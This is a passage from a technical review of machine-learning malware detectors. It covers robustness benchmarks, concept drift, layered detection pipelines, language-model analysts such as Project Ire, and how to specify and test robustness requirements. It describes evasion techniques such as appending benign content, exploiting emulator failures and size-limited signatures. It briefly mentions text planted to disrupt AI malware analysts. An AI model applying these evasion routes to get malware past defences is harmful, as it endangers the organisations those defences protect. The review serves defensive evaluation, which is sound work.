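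Anderson and Roth did not choose those features to resist attack, so the benchmark is better evidence for using expert knowledge than for planning against attackers. The smoothed detectors are the only ones in the benchmark designed for robustness, and their results were disappointing.

### Why smoothing made the best network less robust

All six smoothing methods reduced BBDNN's robustness, from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.62. They also reduced MalConv's, from 0.18 to between 0.05 and 0.14.

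Ponte and colleagues think the voting is responsible. Each vote depends on a small part of the file. After an attacker adds content from harmless programs, many of those parts consist almost entirely of the added content, so votes for "harmless" can outnumber votes for "malicious". The certificates remain valid because they never covered additions of that size.

BBDNN may also have lost an advantage, since on its own it ignores everything after the first 100 kilobytes of a file. Two of the chunk methods take chunks from across the file, so content added after that point also affects the vote. Those two methods gave the lowest scores, 0.45 and 0.50.

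The smoothed detectors had an easier test than the others. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing, so they faced only files altered to fool other detectors. This makes the losses for BBDNN and MalConv more convincing, since a direct attack would probably have made them larger. Smoothing raised the robustness of the weaker networks, NGramConv and AvastConv, in 11 of 12 cases, though never above 0.19. Those gains are less convincing because the unsmoothed versions had faced attacks aimed at them.

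### Does BBDNN refute the claim about raw bytes?

Kolosnjaji and colleagues claimed that learning algorithms cannot find hard-to-manipulate signs of malware unless designers plan for it. BBDNN looks like a counterexample, because after ordinary training it was almost as robust as the boosted trees.

BBDNN's short input window may explain much of that result, as Ponte and colleagues acknowledge, because content added beyond the window cannot affect the score. The robustness formula makes this matter more because it weights every byte of budget equally. If the largest change is 2,000,000 bytes, budgets up to the 10,000 bytes used in the 2018 experiment make up only 0.5% of the range, so a detector could fail completely against changes of that size and its robustness score would barely drop. The boosted trees did slightly better than BBDNN until the additions reached a few megabytes.

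The tests also don't measure the weakness that a short window creates. They all alter or add nonfunctional content, and none checks whether the detector catches malicious code beyond the first 100 kilobytes.

Window length cannot be the whole explanation, however. MalConv has the longest window and scored 0.18, while AvastConv and NGramConv, whose windows are a quarter as long, scored 0.01 and 0.06. The number of layers does not obviously explain the difference either, since BBDNN has five layers of filters and AvastConv has four. Training BBDNN with a two-million-byte window, or MalConv with a 100-kilobyte one, would show how much window length matters.

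The results support a narrower claim than the one from 2018. Most byte-based networks trained only for accuracy are fragile, and measuring their accuracy does not reveal this. But reading raw bytes does not by itself make a network fragile against added content. BBDNN does not cleanly refute the 2018 claim, though, because nobody in this benchmark attacked it with full knowledge of the model, and the tests used unpacked programs from the same period as its training data.

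### How much the weights matter

First place depends on the choice of equal weights. The boosted trees lead BBDNN by less than 0.01. If speed counted for 30% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest divided equally, BBDNN would come first. If speed were excluded, BBDNN with random deletion would rise from 22nd place to fourth.

The speed scores imply that a company scanning a million files a day would need one computer like the one in the tests to run BBDNN, two to run the boosted trees, and about 35 to run BBDNN with random deletion. The company might reject a detector that needs 35 computers, but a second computer is a minor expense.

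Averaging also lets one strength make up for an unrelated weakness. MalConv has a higher average than BBDNN with random deletion because its speed outweighs its poor robustness, though a fast verdict is of little use if an attacker can easily reverse it. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android benchmark that avoids this by giving durability a separate track with its own winner. Ponte and colleagues offer an online tool that lets users change the weights in the average.

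### Concept drift and the TESSERACT studies

The durability scores measure the effect of concept drift. McFadden and colleagues count three changes as drift. The mix of programs can change, for example when developers adopt a new compiler, and so can the proportion that are malware. The meaning of a feature can also change, as when legitimate publishers start using a compression method that only malware authors used before.

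Many early studies split their files at random, which hid the drop in performance on newer malware. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two published Android detectors on 129,728 apps. With random splits, their F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. A random split usually puts some members of each malware family in the training set, so the detector has already seen a relative of nearly everything in the test, whereas in practice new families appear after training.

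Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. All training files must be older than all test files.
2. The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old programs from new ones.
3. The share of malware in the test must be realistic.

The third rule matters because F1 rises with the share of malware. One detector scored 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.94 when 90% were. EXE-Bench's accuracy score breaks the first rule because the files were split at random, and more than half of the files are malicious. At the company that receives 1,000 malicious files among a million harmless ones, a detector that catches 99% of the malware and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files would have an F1 score of only about 0.17. The scores are therefore useful for comparing detectors but do not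 predict performance in use.

TESSERACT also introduced a single number for durability, the area under the F1 curve over time, which gives each month about the same weight. Ponte and colleagues object that a nearly empty period can distort it. In their example, a period with two files and an F1 score of 0 and another with 100 files and a score of 0.8 average 0.4, although the detector did well on nearly all the files. Their method weights each period by its number of files, which gives 0.78. But it also gives 43% of the weight to the last four months, because so many of the files date from then. A company that wants to know how a detector will do in its second year would learn more from the scores for each period.

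### Drift in Windows programs

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to Windows. They trained boosted trees on three months of EMBER data from 2017 and tested them on the following 21 months. The area under the F1 curve was 0.80, compared with about 0.50 for two Android detectors over four years. They attribute the slower drift to Windows developing more slowly than Android. Part of the decline may be due to the EMBER researchers choosing to include more elusive malware in the 2018 data.

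In EXE-Bench, the performance of even the most durable detectors rose and fell from period to period rather than declining steadily. Some of this may come from wrong dates. Ponte and colleagues relied on each program's compile timestamp, which its author can set to anything. After they discarded implausible values, only about 43,500 of the 125,921 later files remained in the ten periods. The date of a file's first submission to VirusTotal was no better, because only a third of the files were there, and 45% of those had submission dates after the dataset was collected.

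*Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared timestamps with first submission dates in EMBER2024, the newer dataset from Joyce and colleagues. The median gap was 203.5 days for harmless files and 3,157 days, more than eight years, for malicious ones. Only 22% of the test files had a timestamp within 30 days of first submission. A large gap does not prove that a timestamp is false, since a program can exist for years before anyone submits it. Honest developers also produce meaningless timestamps, for instance with build tools that replace the date so that identical code always gives an identical file. Raff and Kapoor tried several kinds of model to predict the true order of files, but none produced a useful ordering.

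A wrong date that still falls within the ten periods barely affects EXE-Bench's durability score, because moving a file from one period to another hardly changes the weighted average. It does much more harm to conclusions about when a detector began to fail. Discarding files with obviously bad timestamps could also bias the score, because it probably removes a larger share of the malware than of the harmless files. In Raff and Kapoor's test files, 48% of malicious programs had such timestamps, compared with 33% of harmless ones.

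### What retraining recovers

A company can retrain a detector after deploying it, and Kan and colleagues measured the effect of doing so monthly on their two Android detectors over four years. Without updates, the areas under the F1 curve were 0.50 and 0.49. Labelling every new app and retraining on all of them raised the figures to 0.79 and 0.82 but required 201,490 labels. That is about 140 a day, while an estimate they cite puts the number of files an average company can label by hand at 80 a day. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain verdicts took 1,993 labels and achieved almost half of the improvement.

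The boosted trees also train faster. In EXE-Bench, training them on stored features took four minutes, compared with six hours for BBDNN and almost 20 for MalConv. Extracting the features of 600,000 files took about seven hours, but this has to happen only once per file.

A company also has to decide when to retrain. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) trained decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024 and compared the rules they learned. Two-month periods worked best. With one comparison method, larger changes in the rules accompanied larger losses of accuracy for every pair of malware families tested.

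### Why a robust detector can still decay

Robustness, as Gimenez and colleagues define it, protects only against altered versions of malware that the detector already flags. A new malware family may not be a transformation of any flagged program. If it does its harm through functions absent from the training files, even a perfectly monotonic detector can give it a low score from the start without violating the guarantee. Drift can also cause false alarms, because as benign programs grow and import more functions, a monotonic detector's scores for them can only rise.

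Adapting to drift does not make a detector robust. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested a Windows detector that regularly adapts to new malware using a few newly labeled samples. White-box changes to its input features fooled it every time, and function-preserving changes to real files fooled it 13% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the first rate to as little as 3.2% and the second to as little as 5.1%, but training against one kind of attack gave no protection against the other.

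Drift and evasion overlap. McFadden and colleagues point out that malware changes partly because its authors try to avoid detection, so some of what researchers measure as drift results from evasion. Datasets rarely record why a file changed.

### EMBER2024 and the files that every product missed

EMBER2024 makes it possible to partly separate the two problems. It contains 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, and Joyce and colleagues dated them by first submission instead of by timestamp. They trained boosted trees on the first 52 weeks and tested them on the next 12. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the trees detected 94.5% of malware.

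They also tested the trees on two harder groups of malicious files, mixed with the same 303,000 harmless ones. The first group was 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training set. The second was the 6,315 files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal initially missed. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every malicious file above every harmless one.

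| Malicious files in the test | Share of test files that are malicious | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the 12 test weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Initially missed by every product | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The first row is not directly comparable with the other two, because precision falls when malware is rare. The other two rows can be compared, and the difference between them is larger than it looks. The trees ranked the new families much better than the missed files, even though the new families made up a smaller share of their test, which should have lowered their score.

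Age does not explain the difference. Joyce and colleagues took the missed files from all 64 weeks, so most are no newer than the training data. By Raff and Kapoor's count, only 605 of the 4,868 Windows programs among them first appeared after the training period. Retraining on recent files would not be enough to catch malware like this, because the trees already had training files from the same weeks as most of it. The missed files have something else in common that makes them hard to detect. Deliberate evasion is a plausible reason, though Joyce and colleagues did not establish how the malware writers made the files.

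## Do other layers of defence make a robust model unnecessary?

EXE-Bench ranked individual models, but antivirus companies sell products with several layers. Signatures usually come first and stop known malware. A static model scores the remaining files, dynamic analysis runs or emulates some of them, and human analysts study a few. An attacker who fools the static model still has to get past the other layers, so a company could reasonably argue that it does not need a robust one.

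Several weak layers can together provide a strong defence. Suppose that signatures miss 50% of manipulated files, the static model misses 40% and dynamic analysis misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 6% of the files get past all three layers.

The figure is less reassuring if attackers can test files against the whole product, as AVCheck's customers could. If each new version of a file has an independent 6% chance of passing, an attacker who tries 50 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The misses of different layers are also probably related, since packing can defeat both signatures and static models.

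The answer depends largely on what each layer can decide. If every layer can raise an alarm and none can clear a file, adding a layer never reduces detection, although it may add false alarms. If a layer can clear files, later layers never examine the ones it clears.

### A pipeline in which any layer can raise the alarm

*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline built from public components. The pipeline first checks each file against about 2,700 signatures written as YARA rules, a common format that combines byte patterns with conditions. The file then goes to MalConv, to boosted trees on EMBER features, and finally to Nebula, a neural network that reads a record of what the program did in an emulator (software that imitates Windows). The analysis stops as soon as one stage raises an alarm.

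The researchers tested the pipeline and its parts on 17,500 malicious and 10,000 harmless files from April 2022.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 34% | 0.9% |
| MalConv | 74% | 4.8% |
| Boosted trees | 75% | 0.3% |
| Nebula | 41% | 0.8% |
| Whole pipeline | 89% | 6.4% |

Nebula did poorly partly because the emulator failed on 45% of the files, and the researchers treated those files as harmless. Treating them as malicious would have raised the pipeline's false alarm rate to 26%.

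The pipeline detected more malware than any of its parts, but its 6.4% false alarm rate would mean 64,000 false alarms a day for the company that scans a million harmless files daily. After the researchers adjusted the detectors' thresholds, the boosted trees alone detected 95% of malware with a 7.1% false alarm rate, while the pipeline detected 92% with a 6.1% rate. Most of the apparent benefit of layering on ordinary malware therefore came from accepting more false alarms.

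Layering helped much more against manipulated files. The researchers added content from harmless programs to 1,000 malicious files that the boosted trees had detected. The trees then missed 388 files when the content was in new sections and 469 when it was at the end of the file. The pipeline, which had detected all the originals, still detected most of the altered versions.

| Layers in use | Detected, content in new sections | Detected, content at the end |
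|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 87% |
| All except dynamic analysis | 76% | 80% |
| All except signatures | 71% | 77% |

The trees alone missed all of these files, so testing the trees alone would have greatly understated the pipeline's security. But about half of the files with new sections that got past the pipeline did so only because the emulator failed and the pipeline treated the failure as "harmless". Many studies discard files whose analysis fails, so their tests would not reveal this weakness.

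### What signatures add

Removing the signatures weakened the defence more than removing dynamic analysis, even though signatures detected only a third of ordinary malware. Rules that match the original file usually still match the altered one, and the new content can trigger other rules, for example when a component that normally appears once in a program appears many times. Signatures missed 20 files in their original form but detected them after new sections were added.

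Some rules applied only to files below a certain size, to avoid false alarms, so a file enlarged past the limit no longer matched. Two files got past the signatures this way. A rule that only looks for certain bytes is monotonic with respect to added content, but adding an upper size limit removes that property. Designers can find these limits by inspecting the rules, though removing them may cause more false alarms.

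A model that runs after signature rules may not need to train on the files those rules already stop. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) removed from their training data 16,329 malicious files that matched a rule, along with known Windows system files. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the rules combined with a model trained on the remaining files did about as well as a model trained on everything. The combination was also more robust to added content.

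However, the rules wrongly flagged about 0.9% of harmless files, and no change to the model's threshold could reduce that. The company would get about 9,000 false alarms a day from the rules alone. Also, only one side of the comparison used the rules, so the comparison does not show that training on less data made the model itself more robust.

### Saving time with two thresholds

Dynamic analysis is slow, and harmless files need the most of it. A malicious file spent an average of 0.2 seconds in the SLIFER pipeline, but a harmless one spent 6.3 seconds because usually no layer flagged it, so it went through all of them. At that speed, the company's million harmless files would take about 73 such workstations a full day to process.

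Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, published in September, measured how far a designer can cut this cost and what the savings do to security. Their system has three stages:

1. Signatures flag known malware. The researchers kept only the 236 YARA rules that had raised no false alarm on the training files. An allowlist clears 2,648 known Windows files.
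2. Boosted trees on EMBER features estimate the probability *p* that a file is malicious.
3. Nebula judges the emulator's record of the program's behaviour.

The standard version of this system has a single threshold in the second stage. The trees flag files that score above it and send the rest to the emulator. The filtered versions use two thresholds, set by a small number δ. The trees clear a file if *p* ≤ δ, flag it if *p* ≥ 1 − δ, and otherwise send it to the emulator.

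The table shows what happens to files with three different scores, assuming that the standard version flags files at 0.9.

| Version | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.50 | *p* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Emulator | Emulator | Flagged |
| Filtered, δ = 0.003 | Emulator | Emulator | Emulator |
| Filtered, δ = 0.037 | Cleared | Emulator | Flagged |

A larger δ saves time because fewer files need emulation. A designer can also save training time by training each stage only on files that earlier stages leave undecided. The researchers compared four designs.

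| Design | Thresholds in second stage | Training files for the trees | Training reports for Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| Version 1 | Two | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| Version 2 | Two | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| Version 3 | Two | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461, depending on δ |

The researchers ran each filtered version with 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037. Including the standard one, this made 37 configurations. The malicious test files dated from April 2022, three months after the training malware. They set each configuration's final threshold to give a false alarm rate of about 1%, and left out files the emulator could not analyse.

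On ordinary files, filtering reduced detection very little. Version 3 with the largest δ detected about 96% of malware, although its Nebula was trained on only 3,373 reports. The standard system took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. This difference in time would probably be greater at a company, because nearly half of the test files were malicious and the early stages usually stopped those. The standard system and Versions 1 and 2 also needed at least 100 hours of training, mostly because emulating a file takes about 8.1 seconds.

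More emulation did not improve detection either. With a very small δ, the trees sent Nebula even most of the files they scored as almost certainly malicious, and Nebula is less accurate than the trees. If only ordinary accuracy and cost mattered, the company would choose a large δ.

### How detection changes when the attacker knows the layers

The researchers then tested four attackers with different levels of knowledge. All four altered the same 700 malicious files by adding content, and none knew how Nebula worked. A file counted as missed if any of an attacker's methods produced a version that got past the whole system.

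| What the attacker knows | Manipulated files that the standard system's signatures stop |
|---|---|
| Neither stage, only a public substitute for the trees | About 75% |
| The signatures | About 25% |
| The trees, but not their thresholds | About 75% |
| Both the signatures and the trees | About 25% |

Signatures correctly stopped only about 13% of all ordinary test files, or perhaps a third of the malware among them. The 75% figure is much higher, probably because the added content itself triggered many of the rules. Attackers who knew the rules could choose content that did not trigger them. They could realistically learn the rules, because vendors often install signatures on customers' computers.

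As the attacker's knowledge increased from the first row of the table to the last, an alteration that fooled the attacker's target became more likely to get past the complete system too. The standard system was the most robust in almost all the tests, and Version 3 was the least robust. Version 3 did best with a δ of about 0.003, where it lost less than 10% of detection on average compared with the standard system.

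The lower threshold explains much of the difference. Suppose an attacker reduces a malicious file's score from 0.98 to 0.02. In the standard system, the file still goes to the emulator, and Nebula may detect it. With a δ of 0.037, the trees classify it as harmless and the analysis ends. The lower threshold keeps harmless files out of the emulator, but it also lets an attacker evade the whole system by evading the trees.

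Training on less data weakened the last stage as well. In Version 3 with the largest δ, Nebula stopped almost none of the manipulated files that reached it. It contributed to the defence only when it had trained on all the reports. Every system in this study had the same signatures, and the versions with filtered training data were less robust than the standard one. The robustness found in the 2025 study therefore probably came from the rules, not the reduced training set.

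Versions 1 and 2 were most robust with a δ of about 0.003 to 0.005, rather than with the smallest δ. A likely reason is that, at very small values, a weaker model's output determines the verdict on files that the trees would otherwise have flagged.

Manipulated files also slow the system down even when it catches them. They are larger, and the system must run the emulator on any that the first two stages neither flag nor clear. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload a product this way.

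These results probably overstate the robustness of all 37 configurations. The researchers altered files to defeat the first one or two stages, then tested them on the whole system. They did not use the whole system's verdict to guide the alterations, because waiting for the emulator at every step would have taken too long. Criminals have used verdicts from whole products to guide their alterations, through services like AVCheck, though probably with fewer attempts per file. The study does not measure the effect of packing separately.

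The researchers recommend the standard system for a company that puts security first and can wait several seconds for a verdict. If the company needs quick verdicts but can accept long training, they recommend Version 1 with a δ of about 0.003.

### Why a test of one model can mislead in either direction

Testing one model alone can understate a product's security, as in SLIFER, where other layers caught most of the files that fooled the trees. With the two-threshold design, it can also overstate security. Suppose a manipulated file scores 0.6. A test of the trees with a threshold of 0.5 counts the file as detected, but in the filtered system the trees cannot flag it, and Nebula may clear it.

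A model's robustness score applies only to the threshold used in the test. It also does not cover files that a later stage cannot analyse, or signatures that stop working when a file grows. A company that relies on layers of defence has to test them together, against an attacker who knows whatever the product reveals.

### Language models as analysts

The final layer has traditionally been analysis by a human expert. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) describes a prototype that does some of this work with a language model. The model calls tools such as decompilers, which turn machine code into something closer to readable source code. It examines the program function by function, records its evidence and gives a verdict. Another tool checks the claims in the model's report against the evidence.

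On a public set of Windows drivers, Ire detected 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Microsoft then gave it nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's other automated systems could classify. It detected 26% of the malware among them and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious.

These three figures imply that a little over half of the difficult files were malicious. If Ire had the same error rates on the company's ordinary traffic, with 1,000 malicious files and a million harmless ones, it would produce 260 correct alarms and 40,000 false ones. It is better suited to files that other layers have already flagged as suspicious, but the difficult files were such a group, and Ire missed about three quarters of the malware among them.

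Microsoft gave a more favourable example in 2026. *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a new variant of a known backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. One of 72 products on VirusTotal flagged the file on 28 May, and seven of 70 flagged it a week later. Ire classified it as malicious from its code in a single run. The case shows that a language model can catch a file that most signatures and static models miss. It does not show how often Ire succeeds, because Microsoft had looked for a sample resembling published malware.

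Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, says in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that the system has disagreed with a human expert several times and turned out to be right. Microsoft plans to use it in its Defender organisation under the name Binary Analyzer.

In a broader test, *MARS* (Choi, 2026) evaluated six language models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The models gave a verdict from a summary of each file, including its imports, text and section data, rather than investigating the code as Ire does. On the Windows files, detection rates ranged from 77% to 99% and false alarm rates from 0.3% to 18.5%. The model with the highest detection rate also raised the most false alarms. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 97% with one false alarm in 297 harmless files, but typically took 29 seconds per file.

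A simple classifier that used only the processor type, file size, entropy, signs of packing and presence of a signature did about as well as the average language model. On Windows, its balanced accuracy (the mean of its success rates on malicious and harmless files) was 93.6%, compared with an average of 92.4% for the six language models. The classifier had the advantage of training on files from the same collection. Still, its success suggests that superficial differences between malicious and harmless files made the test easy, so the language models' scores are weak evidence that they can analyse what the programs do.

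Choi also altered the summaries for 182 files and gave them to three of the models. Removing suspicious indicators reduced detection by 10 percentage points, and adding harmless-looking material reduced it by 4.4. These losses are much smaller than MalConv's, but Choi did not tune the changes to fool the models or make them in real program files.

The models' decisions also varied between runs on the same file. Choi ran three of the models ten times on each of 30 Windows files. For only 70% to 90% of the files, depending on the model, was the decision to raise an alarm or not the same in all ten runs. If a product runs such a model only once each time a file is submitted, an attacker could sometimes evade detection by submitting the same file again.

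A fixed scoring formula did not solve these problems. Choi had the models list suspicious behaviours, then used the formula to turn each list into a verdict. This makes the calculation easier to inspect and revise, but it reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. When the indicators were missing, detection fell by 29 points with the formula and by 10 without it.

The six models did not include the strongest commercial ones. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but they would still need protection from text planted to disrupt AI analysis. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) advises analysts to run the AI agent in an isolated lab for this reason, and to verify its findings themselves.

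At Choi's assumed prices, checking a million files with a language model would cost roughly $3,000 to $6,000 a day. A large company could afford that, but even a 0.3% false alarm rate would create about 3,000 false alarms. A detailed investigation like Ire's would presumably cost more. Companies are therefore likely to reserve language models for doubtful files, which an earlier stage must identify. If an attacker can get a file cleared at that stage, it never reaches the language model.

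### When a layered product can meet the requirement

A company can apply the robustness requirement to the whole product rather than to each model. The product meets it if some layer keeps flagging the malware after every allowed change, and no other layer can overrule the alarm or clear the file first. A fragile static model is then acceptable, because fooling it does not change the final verdict. Incer and colleagues' either-or rule works this way, although its guarantee covers only the files that the monotonic detector flags.

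Other layers of defence move the weak point instead of removing it if they depend on attackers not knowing the signatures, if they treat a file as harmless when its analysis fails, or if a fragile model decides which files the stronger layers examine. That model needs robustness more than the other layers do, even if it never makes the final decision on a doubtful file.

A monotonic detector might be a good choice for this position, because adding content to a malicious file that originally scored above δ could not make the detector clear it. The emulator or analyst would still have to recognise the file as malicious. None of the three studies of layered detectors tried a monotonic model here, and because such models are less accurate, they might send many more harmless files to the emulator or analyst.

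Some products run signatures and a static model on the customer's computer but do dynamic analysis in the cloud. Ponte and colleagues point out that malware can get past the local stages and compromise the computer before the cloud analysis finishes. The later layers can meet a requirement to prevent harm only if the product blocks the file until they finish, which could delay an unfamiliar harmless program by several seconds.

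## How should the requirement be written, tested and enforced?

In 2018 Kolosnjaji and colleagues called robustness a crucial design characteristic, but they did not set a level that a detector has to reach. A buyer who wants to hold a supplier to robustness needs a sentence with numbers in it. This one has six blanks to fill:

> For [class of changes], up to [budget], by an attacker with [knowledge], the product flags at least [share] of malicious files at a false alarm rate of at most [rate], for [period] after release.

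Let *D*(ε, *t*) be the detection rate at time *t* after release, when attackers with the stated knowledge make the stated changes within budget ε. Let *F*(*t*) be the false alarm rate at that time. The product meets the requirement if

*D*(ε, *t*) ≥ *d* and *F*(*t*) ≤ α for every *t* from 0 to *T*,

where *d*, α and *T* are the numbers in the last three blanks. Leaving a blank empty usually makes the requirement worthless. If it doesn't mention knowledge, for example, a supplier can test against an attacker who guesses at random and pass.

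### An invented product: an email scanner

Suppose a company sells a scanner that checks program files attached to email and holds each message until it has a verdict. A large customer receives 50,000 harmless program files a day. The company might fill in the blanks like this:

| Blank | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Edits to unused header bytes, and added content that does nothing | Both take an attacker little effort |
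| Budget | Any size up to 25 MB | The mail system refuses larger attachments |
| Knowledge | The attacker has a copy of the product and can test 1,000 versions of each file | Anyone can buy the product |
| Detection rate | 90% after the changes | Ordinary malware gets a separate target of 95% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 50 held messages a day, few enough for staff to review |
| Period | Six months without retraining | Some customers are slow to install updates |

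The attachment limit gives this product a natural change budget. Most products have no such limit, so any budget their designers choose will be partly arbitrary.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines standard terms for the attacker's knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Grey-box attackers fall between the white-box and black-box settings because they know only part of the system. An example is someone who has taken the scanner apart but has never seen its training data. The allowance of 1,000 versions is not excessive, since NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

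The specification leaves out packing and rewritten code, and a buyer could easily overlook the omission. It should list each on a separate line, even if the supplier promises nothing about either.

### What each design method can promise

The results so far show roughly which blanks each method could fill for this scanner.

| Method | What it can promise | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A measured detection rate against white-box attackers, at 0.1% false alarms | The best network still missed 17% of files with appended bytes, and those files had grown by at most 5% |
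| Monotonic detector | Resistance to additions of any size, even from an attacker who knows the model, if no addition lowers a feature | Incer and colleagues' version detected 62% of ordinary malware, at a false alarm rate of 1% |
| Random deletion | Proof against small edits of any kind, including edits to the unused header bytes | The proof covers at most a few hundred bytes |
| Chunk voting | Proof against additions that fill whole chunks | The additions can't exceed the file's own length, and one test found over 2.5% false alarms |

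None of these methods fills the last blank, because resistance to altered versions of known malware does not help against new families.

Judging by published figures, no single model meets the specification. But the scanner holds messages, so the company has time to use several layers. It could run a monotonic detector beside an ordinary model, flag anything that either detects, and send the rest to an emulator. Incer and colleagues' combined system guaranteed detection of 56% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The guaranteed share would probably be lower at 0.1%, and the company would have to test whether the other layers raise the total to 90%. It could then specify the guaranteed share as a proven minimum and the total as a measured result.

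### Detection at each change budget

A security evaluation curve shows how the detection rate falls as the change budget grows. To draw one, a tester takes *n* malicious files, makes altered versions of each at increasing budgets, and calculates

*D*(ε) = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ(ε),

where *c*ᵢ(ε) is 1 if the product flags the original file *i* and every tested version of it within budget ε, and 0 otherwise. The curve can only fall as ε grows, because a larger budget includes all the versions that a smaller one allowed.

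This formula counts files. Counting altered versions instead, as Ponte and colleagues do in EXE-Bench, can make a product look much safer than it is. Suppose a tester applies ten methods to every file, and each method gets a different tenth of the files past the product. The product flags 90% of the altered versions, but every file has one version that gets through, which is all an attacker needs.

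The requirement sets a minimum detection rate at one budget, but detection rates at other budgets are also useful. Two scanners might both flag 91% of files at the required budget of 25 MB of added content, while one flags 92% of unaltered files and the other 99%. The second is better against attackers who make smaller changes.

### Tests designed for the particular defence

A defence can do well against existing manipulated files and badly against files made to defeat it. For one kind of change, a defence tested in *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (2024) caught about 90% of files altered to fool the undefended model, but 18% of files altered to fool the defence itself.

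According to NIST, researchers have often published defences after testing them against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks have then broken them. NIST cites one study that bypassed 13 defences by designing an attack for each, and it recommends testing with tailored attacks like these over standard ones.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the detector's robustness. When Fleshman and colleagues attacked ordinary MalConv, the attack failed on 4.6% of the files. For all of them, numerical rounding had set the original score to exactly 1, so the attack had no information about how to lower it. The researchers note that a persistent attacker could get around this. Counting those files as successes for the detector would overstate its robustness.

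Testers should know the full design of the product, even if the specification assumes a less informed attacker. They may have only a few weeks, while attackers have as long as the product is on sale, and the extra knowledge partly makes up for the difference.

### Working files, unfamiliar changes and later malware

An altered file counts as a successful attack only if it still works. A tester can check this by running the original and the altered file in a sandbox and comparing what they do. Programs can behave slightly differently from one run to the next, so the tester should also run the original twice to see how much variation is normal.

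Files broken by alteration should not count as either detected or missed. The tester should report how many there were, because the files that still work may be unusually simple.

The tester should also keep some kinds of change secret from the supplier. In McFadden and colleagues' Android experiment, hardened detectors resisted the code fragments used in training but failed against most attacks once attackers had new fragments. A test limited to the familiar fragments would have greatly overstated the detectors' robustness.

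To check the six-month period without waiting six months, the supplier can train a copy of the product on files that are at least six months old, and the tester can test it on newer ones. The tester should also alter the newer malware, to measure the effects of ageing and manipulation together. A detector may only narrowly flag malware from an unfamiliar family, and a small change is then enough to get the file past it.

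All these tests should use the complete product, with every layer in place. Ponte and colleagues point out that a product must always return a verdict, so its designers have to decide what happens when a layer fails. For the email scanner, the safe choice is to hold the message, and held messages must count towards the false alarm rate. The specification also needs a time limit, because a scanner that delayed all email by an hour would be of little use even if it caught every manipulated file. NIST has a separate category, energy-latency attacks, for attempts to slow a system down.

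### How many test files are enough?

Suppose a product misses a share *p* of manipulated files. The chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. With none in 5,000, it is about 0.06%.

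The email scanner is allowed some failures, so the tester needs a different calculation. With 2,000 manipulated files and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the scanner passes at 95% confidence if it misses no more than 177. A scanner with a true detection rate of 91% would miss 180 on average, so it would fail more often than not even though it meets the requirement. The supplier must therefore aim well above the minimum or pay for a larger test. By the same calculation, the false alarm limit of 0.1% allows the scanner no more than 83 alarms on 100,000 harmless files.

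These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but malware comes in families, and a change that works on one member will often work on the others. If 300 test files came from only ten families, and all members of each family behaved alike, the test would amount to ten trials. A perfect result would then show only that the miss rate is probably below 26%.

Repeated testing can also produce a perfect score by chance. A detector that misses 1% of manipulated files has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a test of 300 such files. If a supplier tries 20 such detectors, each on a fresh set of 300 files, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63%. The supplier should choose a detector first and then test it on files that played no part in the choice.

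Testing more files also cannot make up for testing a narrow range of changes. The 0.06% bound applies only to the kinds of change that the tester tried, with the same search method and effort, so detecting all 5,000 files after content was appended to them provides no bound for packing.

### Updates that bring back old errors

A product that passes at release may fail after its next update. Ghiani and colleagues call it a security regression when an update makes a detector miss malware that it used to catch. They measure such reversals with the negative flip rate,

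NFR = (1/*N*) Σ 𝟙[*f*_old(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and *f*_new(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ],

where 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the share of the *N* test files that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

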